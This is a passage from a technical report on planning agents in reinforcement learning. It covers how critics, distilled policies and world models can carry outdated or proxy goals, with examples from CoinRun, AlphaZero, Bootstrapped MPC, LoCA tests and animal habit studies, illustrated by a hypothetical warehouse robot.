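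The distilled network could fail to finish games it was winning, a weakness that its ratings do not show. In an overwhelming position, several moves may all score close to 100%, whether they lead to checkmate in three moves or in five. The network keeps no record of the plan it was following, so it could switch between winning plans without completing any of them, risking a draw or even a loss. To fix this, the researchers brought back search by letting Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all five scored above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed.

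### The loop between search and policy

AlphaZero uses both a policy and a search, and each helps to improve the other. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) call this method expert iteration and test it on the board game Hex. In each round, the current policy plays games to generate positions, and a tree search finds a good move in each position. A new policy then learns to predict the search's moves, while a value network (the critic in this report) learns from the results of games. Both networks guide the next round's search, so it produces better training data for the next networks. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) places AlphaZero in the same family of methods. If the search never improved, the online form of expert iteration would be the same as DAgger.

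The policy makes the search much stronger. A search guided by the Hex policy won 97% of games against an ordinary search with the same number of simulations. Running the network halved the search's speed, but doubling the simulations of an ordinary search would have raised its win rate to only 56%.

Anthony and colleagues also recovered some of the information that a list of actions leaves out. They trained one network to predict only the search's final move and another to predict the share of the search's 10,000 simulations that went to each move. The two mispredicted the final move about equally often, in 47.0% and 47.7% of positions, but the second network was 50 Elo points stronger. The shares show which decisions were close, so the network can concentrate on decisions where the choice of move matters. Three further rounds of DAgger added 120 points, after which the policy alone won 87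 of 162 games against the search it had copied.

For the warehouse robot, a 52 to 48 split between two aisles would mean the choice hardly matters, and a 99 to 1 split would mean it matters. Neither split would show whether the reason for the preference was water or a yellow sign.

The loop can also confirm a bad habit. In the Hex program, each move gets a bonus in the search:

bonus = 100·p / (n + 1)

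Here p is the probability that the policy gives to the move and n is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose a robot uses the same rule, and its policy gives 90% to a detour around a yellow sign and 1% to the dry aisle behind the sign. After one try of each, the bonuses are 45 and 0.5, compared with an average result of at most 1. The detour's bonus doesn't fall to 0.5 until the search has tried it 179 times. A search with 100 simulations therefore spends nearly all of them on the detour, and the next policy, trained on its records, learns to take the detour again. The critic gets hardly any results from the dry aisle. A search with 10,000 simulations has plenty left to discover that the aisle is the better route.

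*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applied the loop to simulated robots. It started from TD-MPC2, whose critic had greatly overestimated rewards on hard tasks. TD-MPC2's fast policy learns to choose actions that the critic scores highly. The policy in Bootstrapped MPC instead learns the planner's action distribution, both the preferred action and how widely its choices spread around it. The planner draws some of its candidate plans from this policy. The critic learns to predict the rewards that would follow if the policy acted, with the world model supplying the next state and reward.

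On the seven hardest tasks in a standard set, Bootstrapped MPC needed an average of 90,000 steps to reach a good score, compared with 360,000 for TD-MPC2. It took 0.87 hours to learn to make a simulated dog walk, compared with 2.03 hours for TD-MPC2. As the planner improves, it redoes only some of its old plans, replanning 20 stored states at every tenth update. This replanning amounts to 0.8% of the training samples and adds 10–20% to the training time.

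Most of the gain from imitating the planner came through the critic. Wang and colleagues gave TD-MPC2 a policy that imitated its planner. Performance did not improve when this policy was used only to guide the search, but it did once the critic learned from the policy's behaviour. This critic predicts how well the policy will do, and its predictions are more relevant to the planner when the policy acts like the planner.

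The same link can carry a learned value from the policy to the critic. If the policy detours around every yellow sign, an accurate forecast of its costs in front of a forgotten sign includes the detour. The forecast is correct for that policy, but the planner treats it as the cost of being in that place.

Bootstrapped MPC's policy scored nearly as well without the planner, and Wang and colleagues suggest using it alone where a robot has to react quickly. But TD-MPC2's policy fell far behind its planner on tasks with dogs and humanoids. Bootstrapped MPC's near-equal scores come from the tasks its policy trained on, so they don't show that the policy could replace the planner on other tasks. If the water in the training tasks were always yellow, for example, a policy that avoids yellow could match a planner that avoids water.

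### Fast planners for frozen world models

*LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) and a system by Li and colleagues (2026) replace most of the search without copying a planner. Both freeze a trained JEPA world model and train a smaller network to propose plans. They run the proposals through the world model and adjust the network to reduce the predicted distance to the goal. The training signal therefore includes a score for each plan, but as in most JEPA planners, that score has no hand-written terms for collisions or wet floors.

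| System | What trains the fast network | What happens to its output |
|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration, AlphaZero | The moves that a tree search prefers | It guides a new search, which can overrule it |
| Bootstrapped MPC | The planner's action distribution | It guides a new search, or acts alone if the designers turn planning off |
| LePlanner | Predicted distance to the goal, with a penalty for unusual actions | The world model simulates each draft, but the final plan runs without a comparison |
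| WARP-JEPA | Predicted distance to the goal, plus similarity to recorded actions | The world model scores several plans and picks the best |

A network trained on a score can learn which plans exploit the world model's errors and then produce them in a single pass. Both systems use recorded actions to guard against this. WARP-JEPA rewards its network when at least one proposal is close to what the demonstrator did. LePlanner only penalises actions that are rare in the recordings. In an early version of LePlanner, removing that penalty left success almost unchanged but raised the share of unusual actions from 19% to 65%.

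LePlanner's network outputs a plan of five blocks, each with five actions. The world model simulates the plan, and the network uses the predicted states and their distances from the goal to correct it. After three corrections, the agent carries out the first block and plans again. Each plan takes 20 simulated steps, compared with 45,000 for the cross-entropy method, a search that repeatedly samples plans and concentrates on the best. LePlanner ran 3 to 49 times faster, depending on the task.

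LePlanner succeeded in all 50 trials of a two-room navigation task, all 50 trials with a simulated arm, and 82% of trials of a cube-moving task. Its headline success rate of 98% on Push-T is from the best of eleven sets of trials, which averaged 94.5%. In a direct comparison on Push-T, LePlanner succeeded in 94% of trials and the cross-entropy method in 34% when they replanned after every block. When they carried out whole plans, LePlanner succeeded in 88% and the cross-entropy method in 90%.

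LePlanner uses the world model to correct its plan, but not to decide whether to keep the correction. When Bansal and colleagues let the network make more corrections than it had made in training, the predicted distance shrank through the fifth correction and grew from the sixth onward, but the network kept changing the plan. A planner that compared the plans by predicted distance would have kept the one from the fifth correction.

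An earlier version of LePlanner also shows that a score can leave behaviour undetermined, just as a list of actions can. Its training loss measured the distance to the goal only at the end of the five-block plan. Consider two plans for a goal one block away:

| Plan | Predicted distance after each block | Early loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives late | 0.090, 0.053, 0.035, 0.023, 0.014 | 0.0140 | 0.1056 |
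| Arrives at once and stays | 0.015, 0.014, 0.014, 0.015, 0.014 | 0.0140 | 0.0221 |

The early loss is the same for both, and the network learned to arrive late. This did little harm when the agent carried out whole plans, with 88% success on Push-T. When it replanned after every block, each new plan moved the deadline back, and success fell to 52%. The researchers call this "horizon-reset procrastination". They fixed it by measuring the distance when the recorded trajectory reached the goal. Unlike the robot that avoids yellow signs, this agent had a flawed training loss that the researchers could find and rewrite.

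WARP-JEPA keeps a stronger check. For long-range planning its network proposes 32 plans, and the frozen world model simulates them all and picks the one predicted to end nearest the goal. A few searches by gradient remain near the end of each episode. Li and colleagues compared the system with full gradient search on 30 world models. The results for models with two planning levels were:

| Task | Success with gradient search | Success with WARP-JEPA | Seconds per episode with gradient search | Seconds with WARP-JEPA |
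|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 40.8% | 64.7% | 25.3 | 1.3 |
| Four-room maze | 83.3% | 100% | 45.1 | 2.9 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 45.3% | 78.7% | 78.9 | 5.7 |
| Moving a cube | 48.0% | 74.0% | 3.4 | 1.2 |

A separate test on Push-T suggests why less search can do better. The predicted final error was 215 for the recorded expert actions, 74 for the plans WARP-JEPA chose, and 17 for the plans gradient search found. Gradient search's much lower predicted error brought no visible benefit. It succeeded in 42% of 150 trials and WARP-JEPA in 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

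The number of proposals mattered more. Success was 18.7% with a single proposal, which left the world model almost nothing to choose from, 38.7% with four and 48.0% with 32. Selection alone was not enough, since picking the best of 32 random plans never succeeded. If the warehouse robot's policy proposed 32 routes and one of them went past a forgotten yellow sign, the planner could use the wet-floor term to favour that route because its floor was dry. If all 32 avoided yellow, the planner could only use the fixed cost to choose among the detours.

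## An experiment in which critic and policy learned different goals

If the warehouse robot detours around a forgotten yellow sign, researchers can't tell from its route whether the critic or the policy is responsible, so they have to test the two networks separately. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) did this with an agent that played a video game, and was the first paper to demonstrate goal misgeneralization by experiment. The agent's critic and policy favoured different things, and neither was what the agent had been rewarded for.

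### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin, which ends the episode. During training, the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, which were too varied for it to succeed by memorising a few sequences of moves.

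The researchers then put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agent still handled the obstacles and enemies well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end, even though the reward function had been correct throughout.

This failure is hard to see in the agent's raw success rate, because an agent that ignores the coin often runs into it on the way. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. Langosco and colleagues used as their baseline how often their agent would have hit an invisible coin, and the agent collected the real coin only somewhat more often.

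### The critic's wall and the policy's direction

To test the critic, Langosco and colleagues collected 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin, and recorded the reward the critic predicted for each. The predicted reward was much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

They also calculated how much a slight change to each pixel would alter the forecast. In the resulting maps, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. Such maps are hard to interpret, and the researchers acknowledge that the coin may have had some influence.

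With a solid wall, an agent that heads for the wall behaves just like one that keeps moving right, so the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. If the policy had matched the critic, the agent would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. In a typical episode, the critic's forecast peaked when the agent was just left of the wall.

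| Part of the agent | What it favoured |
|---|---|
| Reward function | Touching the coin |
| Critic | Being at the end wall |
| Policy | Moving right |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this experiment to explain goal misgeneralization and describes the agent as heading for the coin's original location. That description fits the critic better than the policy, which ran past the location whenever it could.

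The difference probably comes from what each network had to learn. Every training episode ended at the coin, so the policy could just keep moving right without ever needing to stop. The critic had to predict how much reward was still to come, and a landmark beside the coin is useful for that.

Garcin and colleagues found a similar division of labour in agents with separate encoders for critic and policy. Compared with shared features, the critic's features carried 41% more information about future reward but 48% less about which action the agent had just taken. The policy's features carried 23% more information about the action but also 37% more about future reward, so the division was incomplete. In the researchers' assembly-line example, an ideal critic's features would not encode whether the part in front of the inspector was defective.

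These measurements concern information rather than goals. The critic and policy in Langosco and colleagues' agent shared most of their image-processing network, so a critic and a policy can learn different goals even when they use largely the same features.

### Whether a correct critic would have been enough

Langosco and colleagues conclude that a policy could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true value of every state. This is an inference, because the critic they tested had also learned wrong values.

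The way PPO trains a policy makes the inference plausible. PPO makes an action more likely when it turns out better than the critic predicted. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, a policy that seeks the coin and one that moves right take the same actions and get the same updates. A perfect critic would also make correct predictions for levels with the coin elsewhere, but those predictions can't correct the policy if the agent never plays such levels.

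The agent could pass through the wall, but no training level had continued beyond it. The critic's lower forecasts there may therefore be errors caused by unfamiliar input, and the policy may simply have kept repeating its usual action. The evidence that the policy was pursuing a goal comes mainly from the long run before the wall, when the agent avoided enemies and obstacles on the way to the wrong place.

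Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test for whether an agent is pursuing the wrong goal or has broken down. It compares how probable the agent's path would be for something seeking a goal with how probable it would be for a "device", a fixed rule that reacts to whatever is in front of it. On artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid, the test gave a probability of more than 99.9% that a path leading efficiently to the wrong square was goal-directed, and about 7% for a path that mostly wandered at random. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so they could not use it to determine whether the CoinRun agent was pursuing a wrong goal.

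### Keys that the agent did not need

In another of their games, the agent collects keys in a maze and uses them to open chests. Each chest takes one key, and only opening chests earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although the delay reduced its discounted reward. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display at the top right of the screen and stayed there for the rest of the episode, leaving chests unopened.

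The Crafter critic had scored a pickaxe highly mainly when there was a diamond to mine, but the agent in the keys experiment treated keys as an end in themselves and kept collecting them when there was nothing left for them to open. The experiment tested only behaviour, so it doesn't show whether this agent's critic also overvalued spare keys.

It is hard to predict which proxy an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour mattered more than shape. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually mattered more. A designer who knew only that the robot's wet floors had yellow, triangular signs could not predict whether the robot would avoid the colour or the shape.

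### How varied the training has to be

Including training levels in which the goal and the proxy require different actions can prevent the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued the coin far more reliably, and a larger share helped more. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) varied the coin's position only within the rightmost 20% of the level, and the agent then found coins anywhere.

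Other tasks need more variety. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then gradually enlarged the region around that corner where the cheese could appear. The agent kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured what share of training levels had to be revealing in three maze games. With ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mix, the share was about 10% in two of the games and about 1% in the third, so the 2% figure from CoinRun is not a general threshold.

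They also prove that training may not teach a policy the goal if the goal and proxy rarely call for different behavior. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, and the two call for different behavior in 1% of levels. A policy that fails completely in those levels but is perfect elsewhere has an average score at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can therefore produce a policy that pursues only the proxy.

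Their remedy is to choose training levels by regret:

regret = best possible score on the level − the policy's score on it

An adversary program searches for the levels with the highest regret. If the policy runs to the corner and ignores the cheese, the adversary chooses levels with the cheese elsewhere, where going to the corner no longer works well. In theory, a policy trained to within 0.01 of the lowest possible worst-case regret would also score within 0.01 of the best possible on any mix of the available levels.

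Real adversaries are less thorough. One method stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and replays them. Another also makes small random edits to stored levels. In the game with cheese in the corner, both methods worked when only 1% of the original levels were revealing. When a separate program calculated the best possible score, the editing method worked in all three games at every share of revealing levels tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

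Without that program, the adversary had to use the best score the agent had ever achieved on a level as its estimate of the best possible score. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than ordinary training in a version of the keys-and-chests game. The agent rarely scored well by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimate was too low there, and the levels the agent most needed to train on seemed to have little regret.

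Selecting levels also cannot help if no revealing level is available. Someone has to put a yellow sign in a dry aisle or give the simulator an editing tool that can. A fixed cost is useful here because the method requires a reward signal that stays correct in unusual levels, and the wet-floor term returns 0 on a dry floor regardless of what is beside it. But these experiments measured the policies' behaviour, so they don't show how much the extra levels would improve a critic.

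### What carries over to a planning agent

The CoinRun agent and LeCun's agent each have a critic that learns from the agent's records, a policy with at least some weights of its own, and a reward or cost function that training cannot change. But the CoinRun agent has no world model or planner, and its policy learns from rewards rather than by copying a search.

These differences affect how much harm each error can do. The CoinRun critic's high score for the wall had no effect during the test, because PPO uses the critic only in training. A planner using the same critic would head for the wall if the coin and the wall were in opposite directions and both beyond the horizon. If the coin were within the horizon, the fixed cost could favour the coin directly, as long as the world model predicted that the agent would touch it.

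A planner with this critic would probably stop at a permeable wall, while a policy distilled from its training runs might go straight through. The agent would then pursue one wrong goal in planning mode and another in reactive mode.

Planning might also filter out some wrong goals. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that agents that propose their own targets pursue fewer wrong ones if they learn to reject those they cannot reach. Learning this would not help in CoinRun, where the wrong goal, the end of the level, is easy to reach.

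AlphaZero resembles LeCun's agent more closely, because its policy learns from a search. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaZero on small games for which they could check the correct result of a position (*Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*). In tic-tac-toe it learned to play perfectly with search, yet in some positions its policy chose a winning move while its value network predicted a loss. The value errors were largest in positions that the agent had rarely or never visited in training. AlphaZero's training loss penalises errors in the policy and in the value, but not disagreement between the two, and someone who looked only at the results of play with search would not have seen that disagreement.

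To measure the disagreement, Grupen and colleagues convert the value network's scores into a probability for each move:

π_v(a) = exp(v(s_a)) / Σ_b exp(v(s_b))

Here v(s_a) is the value of the position after move a. They then used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the search's move probabilities were from these. By making AlphaZero play its lowest-rated moves, they found 52,768 endgame positions in Connect Four that its value network badly misjudged. The average divergence in those positions was 0.975. It fell to 0.425 when the agent sometimes used the value network to choose moves in training and trained on symmetrical versions of positions.

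The divergence can be above zero even when the networks agree. If one of seven moves wins and the others lose, a perfect value network gives the winning move a probability of 55% under this formula, and the divergence between these probabilities and those of a search that is certain of the same move is 0.59. The study also didn't test whether either network consistently favoured something other than winning. It therefore shows that a critic and a search-trained policy can contradict each other, but not that they have different goals.

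A poor forecast can also come from lack of experience. *Dream-MPC* (2026) used TD-MPC2's critic to predict the rewards of Bootstrapped MPC's much stronger policy on a simulated dog-running task. When TD-MPC2 was trained without planning, its critic's forecast was almost the same for every episode and always much too low. The errors were much smaller when TD-MPC2 was trained with its planner, probably because the planner had explored more good actions.

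### A direct test

In *When Search Teaches Style*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) offer a useful design for testing a planning agent directly. They added hand-written tactical hints to the search in an AlphaZero program and switched the hints on or off separately for training and testing. The network never received the hints as inputs, so it could learn from them only through the search's moves and the games that resulted.

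When tested without hints, a Go program that had trained with them made the required defensive move in 33.8% of positions, compared with 0.6% for one that had trained without them. In the board game Gomoku, the figures were 26.3% and 13.8%. The networks trained with hints had therefore kept part of the search's behaviour when the hints were off. With the hints on, both programs were almost always right in both games. In a separate comparison, the benefit of training with hints fell from 17.3 percentage points on familiar patterns to 1.3 on new ones.

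Researchers could simulate the warehouse robot in a setting small enough to calculate the true long-run fixed cost of every state. They would train the agent only in dry aisles without signs and wet aisles with signs, then have it choose between a dry aisle with a sign and a wet aisle without one. If it chose wrongly, they could find the source of the error by replacing trained parts with exact ones.

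| What chooses the route | World model | Critic | Likely source if the robot takes the wet aisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Exact | Exact | The search |
| Planner | Exact | Trained | The critic |
| Planner | Trained | Exact | The world model |
| Policy distilled from the fully trained planner | – | – | The planner's habits or the policy's own learning |
| Policy distilled from the planner with exact parts | – | – | The policy's own learning |

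The planner's horizon would have to end before the aisles begin. Otherwise the planner would score the floor directly with the fixed cost, and the critic's error might not affect the choice. The researchers should also test the choice in many layouts to distinguish a consistent preference from random errors.

The world model should be tested separately because it can fail in the same unfamiliar situations. *AnyGoal* (2026) tested a range of world models on behaviour that was directed at new goals and combined states and actions from the training data in new ways. The models' predictions were often poor. If the robot's world model predicted water behind every yellow sign, the planner would avoid the dry aisle even with a perfect critic.

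Bootstrapped MPC would suit the test because Wang and colleagues already train its policy to imitate a planner and can run it alone. The condition in the last row of the table would directly test Langosco and colleagues' inference. If a policy distilled from a planner with an exact critic still avoided yellow signs, repairing the critic would not be enough to make the robot's reactive mode follow the fixed cost.

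## What the learned parts do when the cost changes

The experiments with coins and keys changed the agent's surroundings but not its reward. Designers can also change the cost in a familiar building and see which habits persist. Suppose staff fit the warehouse robot with wheels that grip wet floors, then set the wet-floor weight u₃ to zero. The planner simulates ten one-metre steps and applies the critic at the end.

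If there is a three-metre puddle five metres ahead, the next plan goes straight through it, because the simulated water that used to add 15 points now adds none, without any retraining. The result is different when two routes differ only beyond the horizon. Suppose the north aisle has six wet metres, and the south route is dry but takes 12 minutes longer on a nearly empty battery, which adds 12 points. The true extra costs are now 0 for the north aisle and 12 for the south route, but the critic still predicts 30 for the north aisle, so the robot goes south. If it had started at the mouth of the north aisle, with all the water inside the horizon, it would have driven through.

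In reactive mode, the robot detours around both the puddle and the aisle, because the policy copies what the planner did under the old cost. Planning mode would do little better if the critic scored every simulated state, as a literal reading of LeCun's formula requires. The critic's outdated forecasts for the four states before the puddle would add nearly 60 points to the total.

Raising a cost is more dangerous than removing one, which leaves the robot too cautious. If u₃ goes from 5 to 50 because the robot now carries electronics, the critic still forecasts 30 points for an aisle that will cost 300. The planner sends the robot toward that aisle and finds the water only when it is within ten metres. In reactive mode, the robot does not respond to the new weight at all.

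### Which part recovers first

The planner needs no new data, but the critic needs labels computed under the new weights, both for wet states and for the states that lead to them. With temporal-difference learning, the correction spreads backwards slowly. Without the discount, the old forecast for a state with ten wet metres ahead is 50. The new label is the next state's fixed cost, now 0, plus that state's old forecast of 45. One pass through the aisle's records therefore lowers the forecast only to 45, and reaching 0 takes ten passes, with a fresh frozen copy of the critic after each.

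The robot also needs such records. While the outdated critic steers it away from distant wet aisles, the robot gets new ones mainly from puddles that appear within the horizon.

The policy recovers last because it learns from the planner, which keeps making detours until the critic is right. If staff retrained the policy the day after changing the wheels, it would learn the old detours again. In an agent like Bootstrapped MPC, the critic predicts the results of following the policy, so its recovery also depends on the policy's, and the two improve in turns.

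### A different cost for every task

These changes can be common even with an immutable cost module, because the configurator sets the weights for each task. Suppose the robot carries cardboard boxes on half its trips, with u₃ at 5, and plastic crates on the other half, with u₃ at 0. A critic that receives only the state will learn the average cost, which is 2.5 points per wet metre, or 15 points for six wet metres. The robot will then take a 12-point detour around the water when it carries crates, although driving through would cost nothing. When it carries boxes and the detour costs 20 points, it will drive through the water at a cost of 30.

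In LeCun's design, the configurator also adjusts the critic and the policy. He suggests that one way it could configure perception and the world model is by giving them extra inputs. The critic and the policy could likewise take the current cost weights u as an input, becoming TC(s, u) and A(s, u). If training covers enough combinations of states and weights, both can respond to a new task immediately.

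They still have to generalize to weights they have not met. With the 12-point detour available, the lowest possible cost of getting past the wet aisle is:

L(u₃) = min(6·u₃, 12)

The best cost rises until the weight u₃ reaches 2 and then stays at 12, because the robot switches to the detour. A critic trained only at weights of 0 and 5 might draw a straight line between the two answers, 0 and 12, and so forecast 4.8 at a weight of 2, where the true cost is 12. Each route's cost rises in a straight line with the weight, and the best cost is the lowest of those lines, so interpolating between two trained weights gives a forecast that is either correct or too low. Extending the line past the trained range gives one that is either correct or too high. A critic trained at 0 and 1 would forecast 30 at a weight of 5, where the true cost is still 12.

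The policy's task is harder because it must switch from one route to the other at exactly the right weight, and training at weights 0 and 5 does not show what that weight is.

Adding the weights as inputs does not remove a proxy either. If yellow signs always stood beside water during training, the critic may have learned to multiply u₃ by the amount of yellow ahead. Setting u₃ to zero then stops the detours, so the robot shows no sign of a persistent learned value. When the weight returns to 5, the robot again avoids signs left behind where there is no water.

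### A reward that changes in one place

*The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test of how fully an agent adapts to a changed reward, based on experiments with people and animals. LoCA stands for local change adaptation. The agent can finish at T1 or T2 and receives no reward anywhere else. At first the reward is 4 at T1 and 2 at T2, so from most starting points the agent should head for T1. Then the reward at T1 drops to 1, and from most starting points the agent should head for T2.

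The agent trains on the original rewards until it has stopped improving. After the change, it trains only in a small zone around T1 that it cannot leave, so it experiences the lower payment but sees nothing of the rest of the world. Finally the researchers let it train everywhere and test it regularly from starting points about halfway between T1 and T2. The score adds up its failures to reach T2:

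regret = Σ (1 − share of test runs that reach T2) × training steps between tests

An agent that applies the change in cost everywhere has zero regret. In a small grid world, a planner that recalculated all its values after every step achieved this. A planner that updated only the value of its current state had a regret of 1,720 steps, and Sarsa, a standard method without a world model, had a regret of 14,920 steps.

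van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered cart has to climb a hill. MuZero had a regret of 2,240 in the best of six reported settings and 6,120 in the worst, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa. It therefore passed on some of the news, but it also needed retraining in places where nothing had changed. They tried PlaNet, another planning agent, but it never learned the original task.

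In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the test by asking whether an agent still confined to the zone around T1 could come close to the best possible score everywhere. They tested PlaNet and DreamerV2 on a simulated two-jointed arm with two targets. DreamerV2 trains a policy and a critic inside its world model. Both agents learned the original task from camera images, but neither adapted to the change.

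Partial adaptation can be worse than none. In a grid world, two simple planners with outdated information mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. Sarsa kept going to T1, as before, and earned 1 point.

### Outdated values and outdated models

MuZero and PlaNet probably failed for different reasons, and LeCun's agent shares only some of them. MuZero's problem lies at least partly in its values, because it stores the value each search produced and later uses it as a training label. Wan and colleagues point out that while MuZero is confined to the zone around T1, the labels for every state outside that zone stay the same. LeCun's critic would have the same weakness if its memory kept old forecasts as labels.

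PlaNet has no critic. It failed because the learned part of its world model that predicts rewards was wrong. When Wan and colleagues left the old records in memory, both PlaNet and DreamerV2 overestimated the reward at T1. When the researchers cleared the memory as the reward changed, the agents learned the new reward but forgot the rewards elsewhere.

A written cost function avoids this error. Its wet-floor term returns the new figure for any state the world model predicts, so the robot doesn't have to learn from experience that water no longer carries a penalty. But the world model can still lose what it learned about a distant aisle, and a cost function can't correctly score a floor that the model predicts badly.

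World models can also contain old behaviour. Van Seijen and colleagues compared models that predict one step ahead with models that predict several steps ahead and leave out the actions in between. The regrets below are in thousands of steps.

| How far the model predicts | Learning the changed task from scratch | After training on the old task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 43.0 | 1.7 |
| 2 steps | 40.3 | 24.9 |
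| 5 steps | 34.5 | 34.8 |

The longer jumps sped up learning from scratch but almost destroyed the agent's ability to adapt, because a forecast of where the agent will be in five steps assumes it will keep acting as before. LeCun's one-step predictor avoids this problem because it takes every action as an input. His design also includes higher-level world models that predict over longer periods, using sub-goals instead of detailed actions. Such a model might learn that "go to the far bay" takes 12 extra minutes because the robot always used to go south.

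Later work repaired much of the forgetting. In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) had the agent delete the oldest record near each new one, instead of the oldest record in the whole memory, as is usual when the memory is full. They used a network trained on random movements to estimate which states are close together. New records from T1 therefore replace old ones from T1, and records from everywhere else stay.

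With this change, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a simpler agent, deep Dyna-Q, all adapted. DreamerV2 estimated the new 1-point reward at about 2.5 with a large ordinary memory and about 1 with local forgetting. On Mountain Car, deep Dyna-Q adapted with about 30,000 stored records, where an ordinary memory of 4.5 million records had failed. But only the rewards changed in these tests, exploration was easy, and the arm needed only about 25 actions to reach a target.

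*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) divides the world model instead. The agent groups states by reward and keeps a separate model and memory for each group. When it gets an unexpected reward in one group, it clears that group's old records and retrains only that group's model. This also let versions of deep Dyna-Q, PlaNet and Dreamer adapt. In a warehouse, the equivalent would be relearning one aisle without changing what the robot knows about the others.

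### Rats that keep pressing the lever

Psychologists tested animals this way long before anyone tested planning agents. In a typical experiment, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The researchers then make the pellets unattractive by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with illness. When the rat returns to the lever, it gets no pellets, so it cannot learn anything new about what pressing brings. A rat that has had moderate training now presses much less, but one that has had extensive training keeps pressing even though it no longer wants the food.

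Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explained this with two systems in the brain. One searches through the likely consequences of an action, as a planner does. The other stores a single number for each action's long-run value, without recording which food that value came from. The brain uses whichever system is less uncertain. Search makes better use of limited experience, but each extra step adds error, so after long training the brain uses the stored value for actions several steps from the food.

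This account also fits some exceptions. Extensively trained rats still responded to the change when they had two actions for two different foods, which gave them less experience with each. They also seemed to adjust their visits to the food tray more readily than their lever presses, though the evidence is weaker. The tray is one step from the food, like the puddle within the robot's horizon, while the lever is further away, like the north aisle.

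Pressing from habit resembles the robot's policy more than its critic. Animals show something closer to the critic when they learn a new action to obtain a signal that used to come with food, even after the food has lost its value. Because the action is new, it can't be an old habit, so the animal must have kept a value for the signal itself. Daw and colleagues suggest that the brain may search partway and then use a stored value for the rest, as a planner with a critic does.

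Their rule for choosing between the systems would not protect the robot. Uncertainty in a stored value comes from past experience, and resetting u₃ adds no experience, so the outdated value looks as reliable as before. The robot has one advantage over the rat, because its designers know exactly when they changed the cost and can make it plan until they have retrained the policy.

In people, practice alone produces such habits much less reliably. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce them through extra practice. In one, students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks, with either 2 or 33 practice trials for each signal. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students so. More practice did not make the students more likely to keep pressing the useless pedal. Two of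 the other attempts tried to replicate the only earlier experiment in which extra training had produced habits in people.

*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* later induced habits with a phone game, although the most engaged players tended to stay flexible despite more training. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, still describe the shift from flexible action to habit as hard to reproduce in people. The argument that learned policies become outdated doesn't depend on this dispute, because a person can think about the disconnected electrode, but a policy that doesn't take the weights as input can't respond to changes in them, however little or much training it has had.

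According to *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026), researchers running human studies can mistake a deliberate action for a habit if they haven't reduced the value of the outcome enough. The robot's designers could make a similar mistake. If its new wheels drain the battery faster on wet floor, some detours still make sense after u₃ goes to zero, so the designers need to compare its routes with the whole new cost, including the battery term.

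### Rescoring the memory

A written cost offers a repair that neither rats nor PlaNet have. After a change of weights, the designers can apply the cost function again to the states in the robot's memory:

new label = u₁′·collision(s) + u₂′·low battery(s) + u₃′·wet floor(s)

The critic can then train on the new labels without the robot moving. An agent that learned its rewards from human ratings would have to ask people to rate its records again. Rescoring also reduces the need to delete old records, because replacing a record's outdated cost makes the record useful again.

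The best evidence that something like this works comes from a simple agent that Wan and colleagues call adaptive linear Dyna. It stores the states it has visited and recalculates their values from its current model of the world and the rewards. On Mountain Car, it came close to the best possible score while still confined to the zone around T1. An earlier version recalculated values for artificial inputs that matched no real state, and it failed. The agent also needed a large memory, because in a small one, states from the zone soon pushed out all the others and the agent stopped updating its values elsewhere. A version with neural networks adapted poorly because its learned reward predictions were inaccurate. A written reward function would replace those predictions, but none of the LoCA studies tested an agent with one, so we don't know how well rescoring would work with a neural critic.

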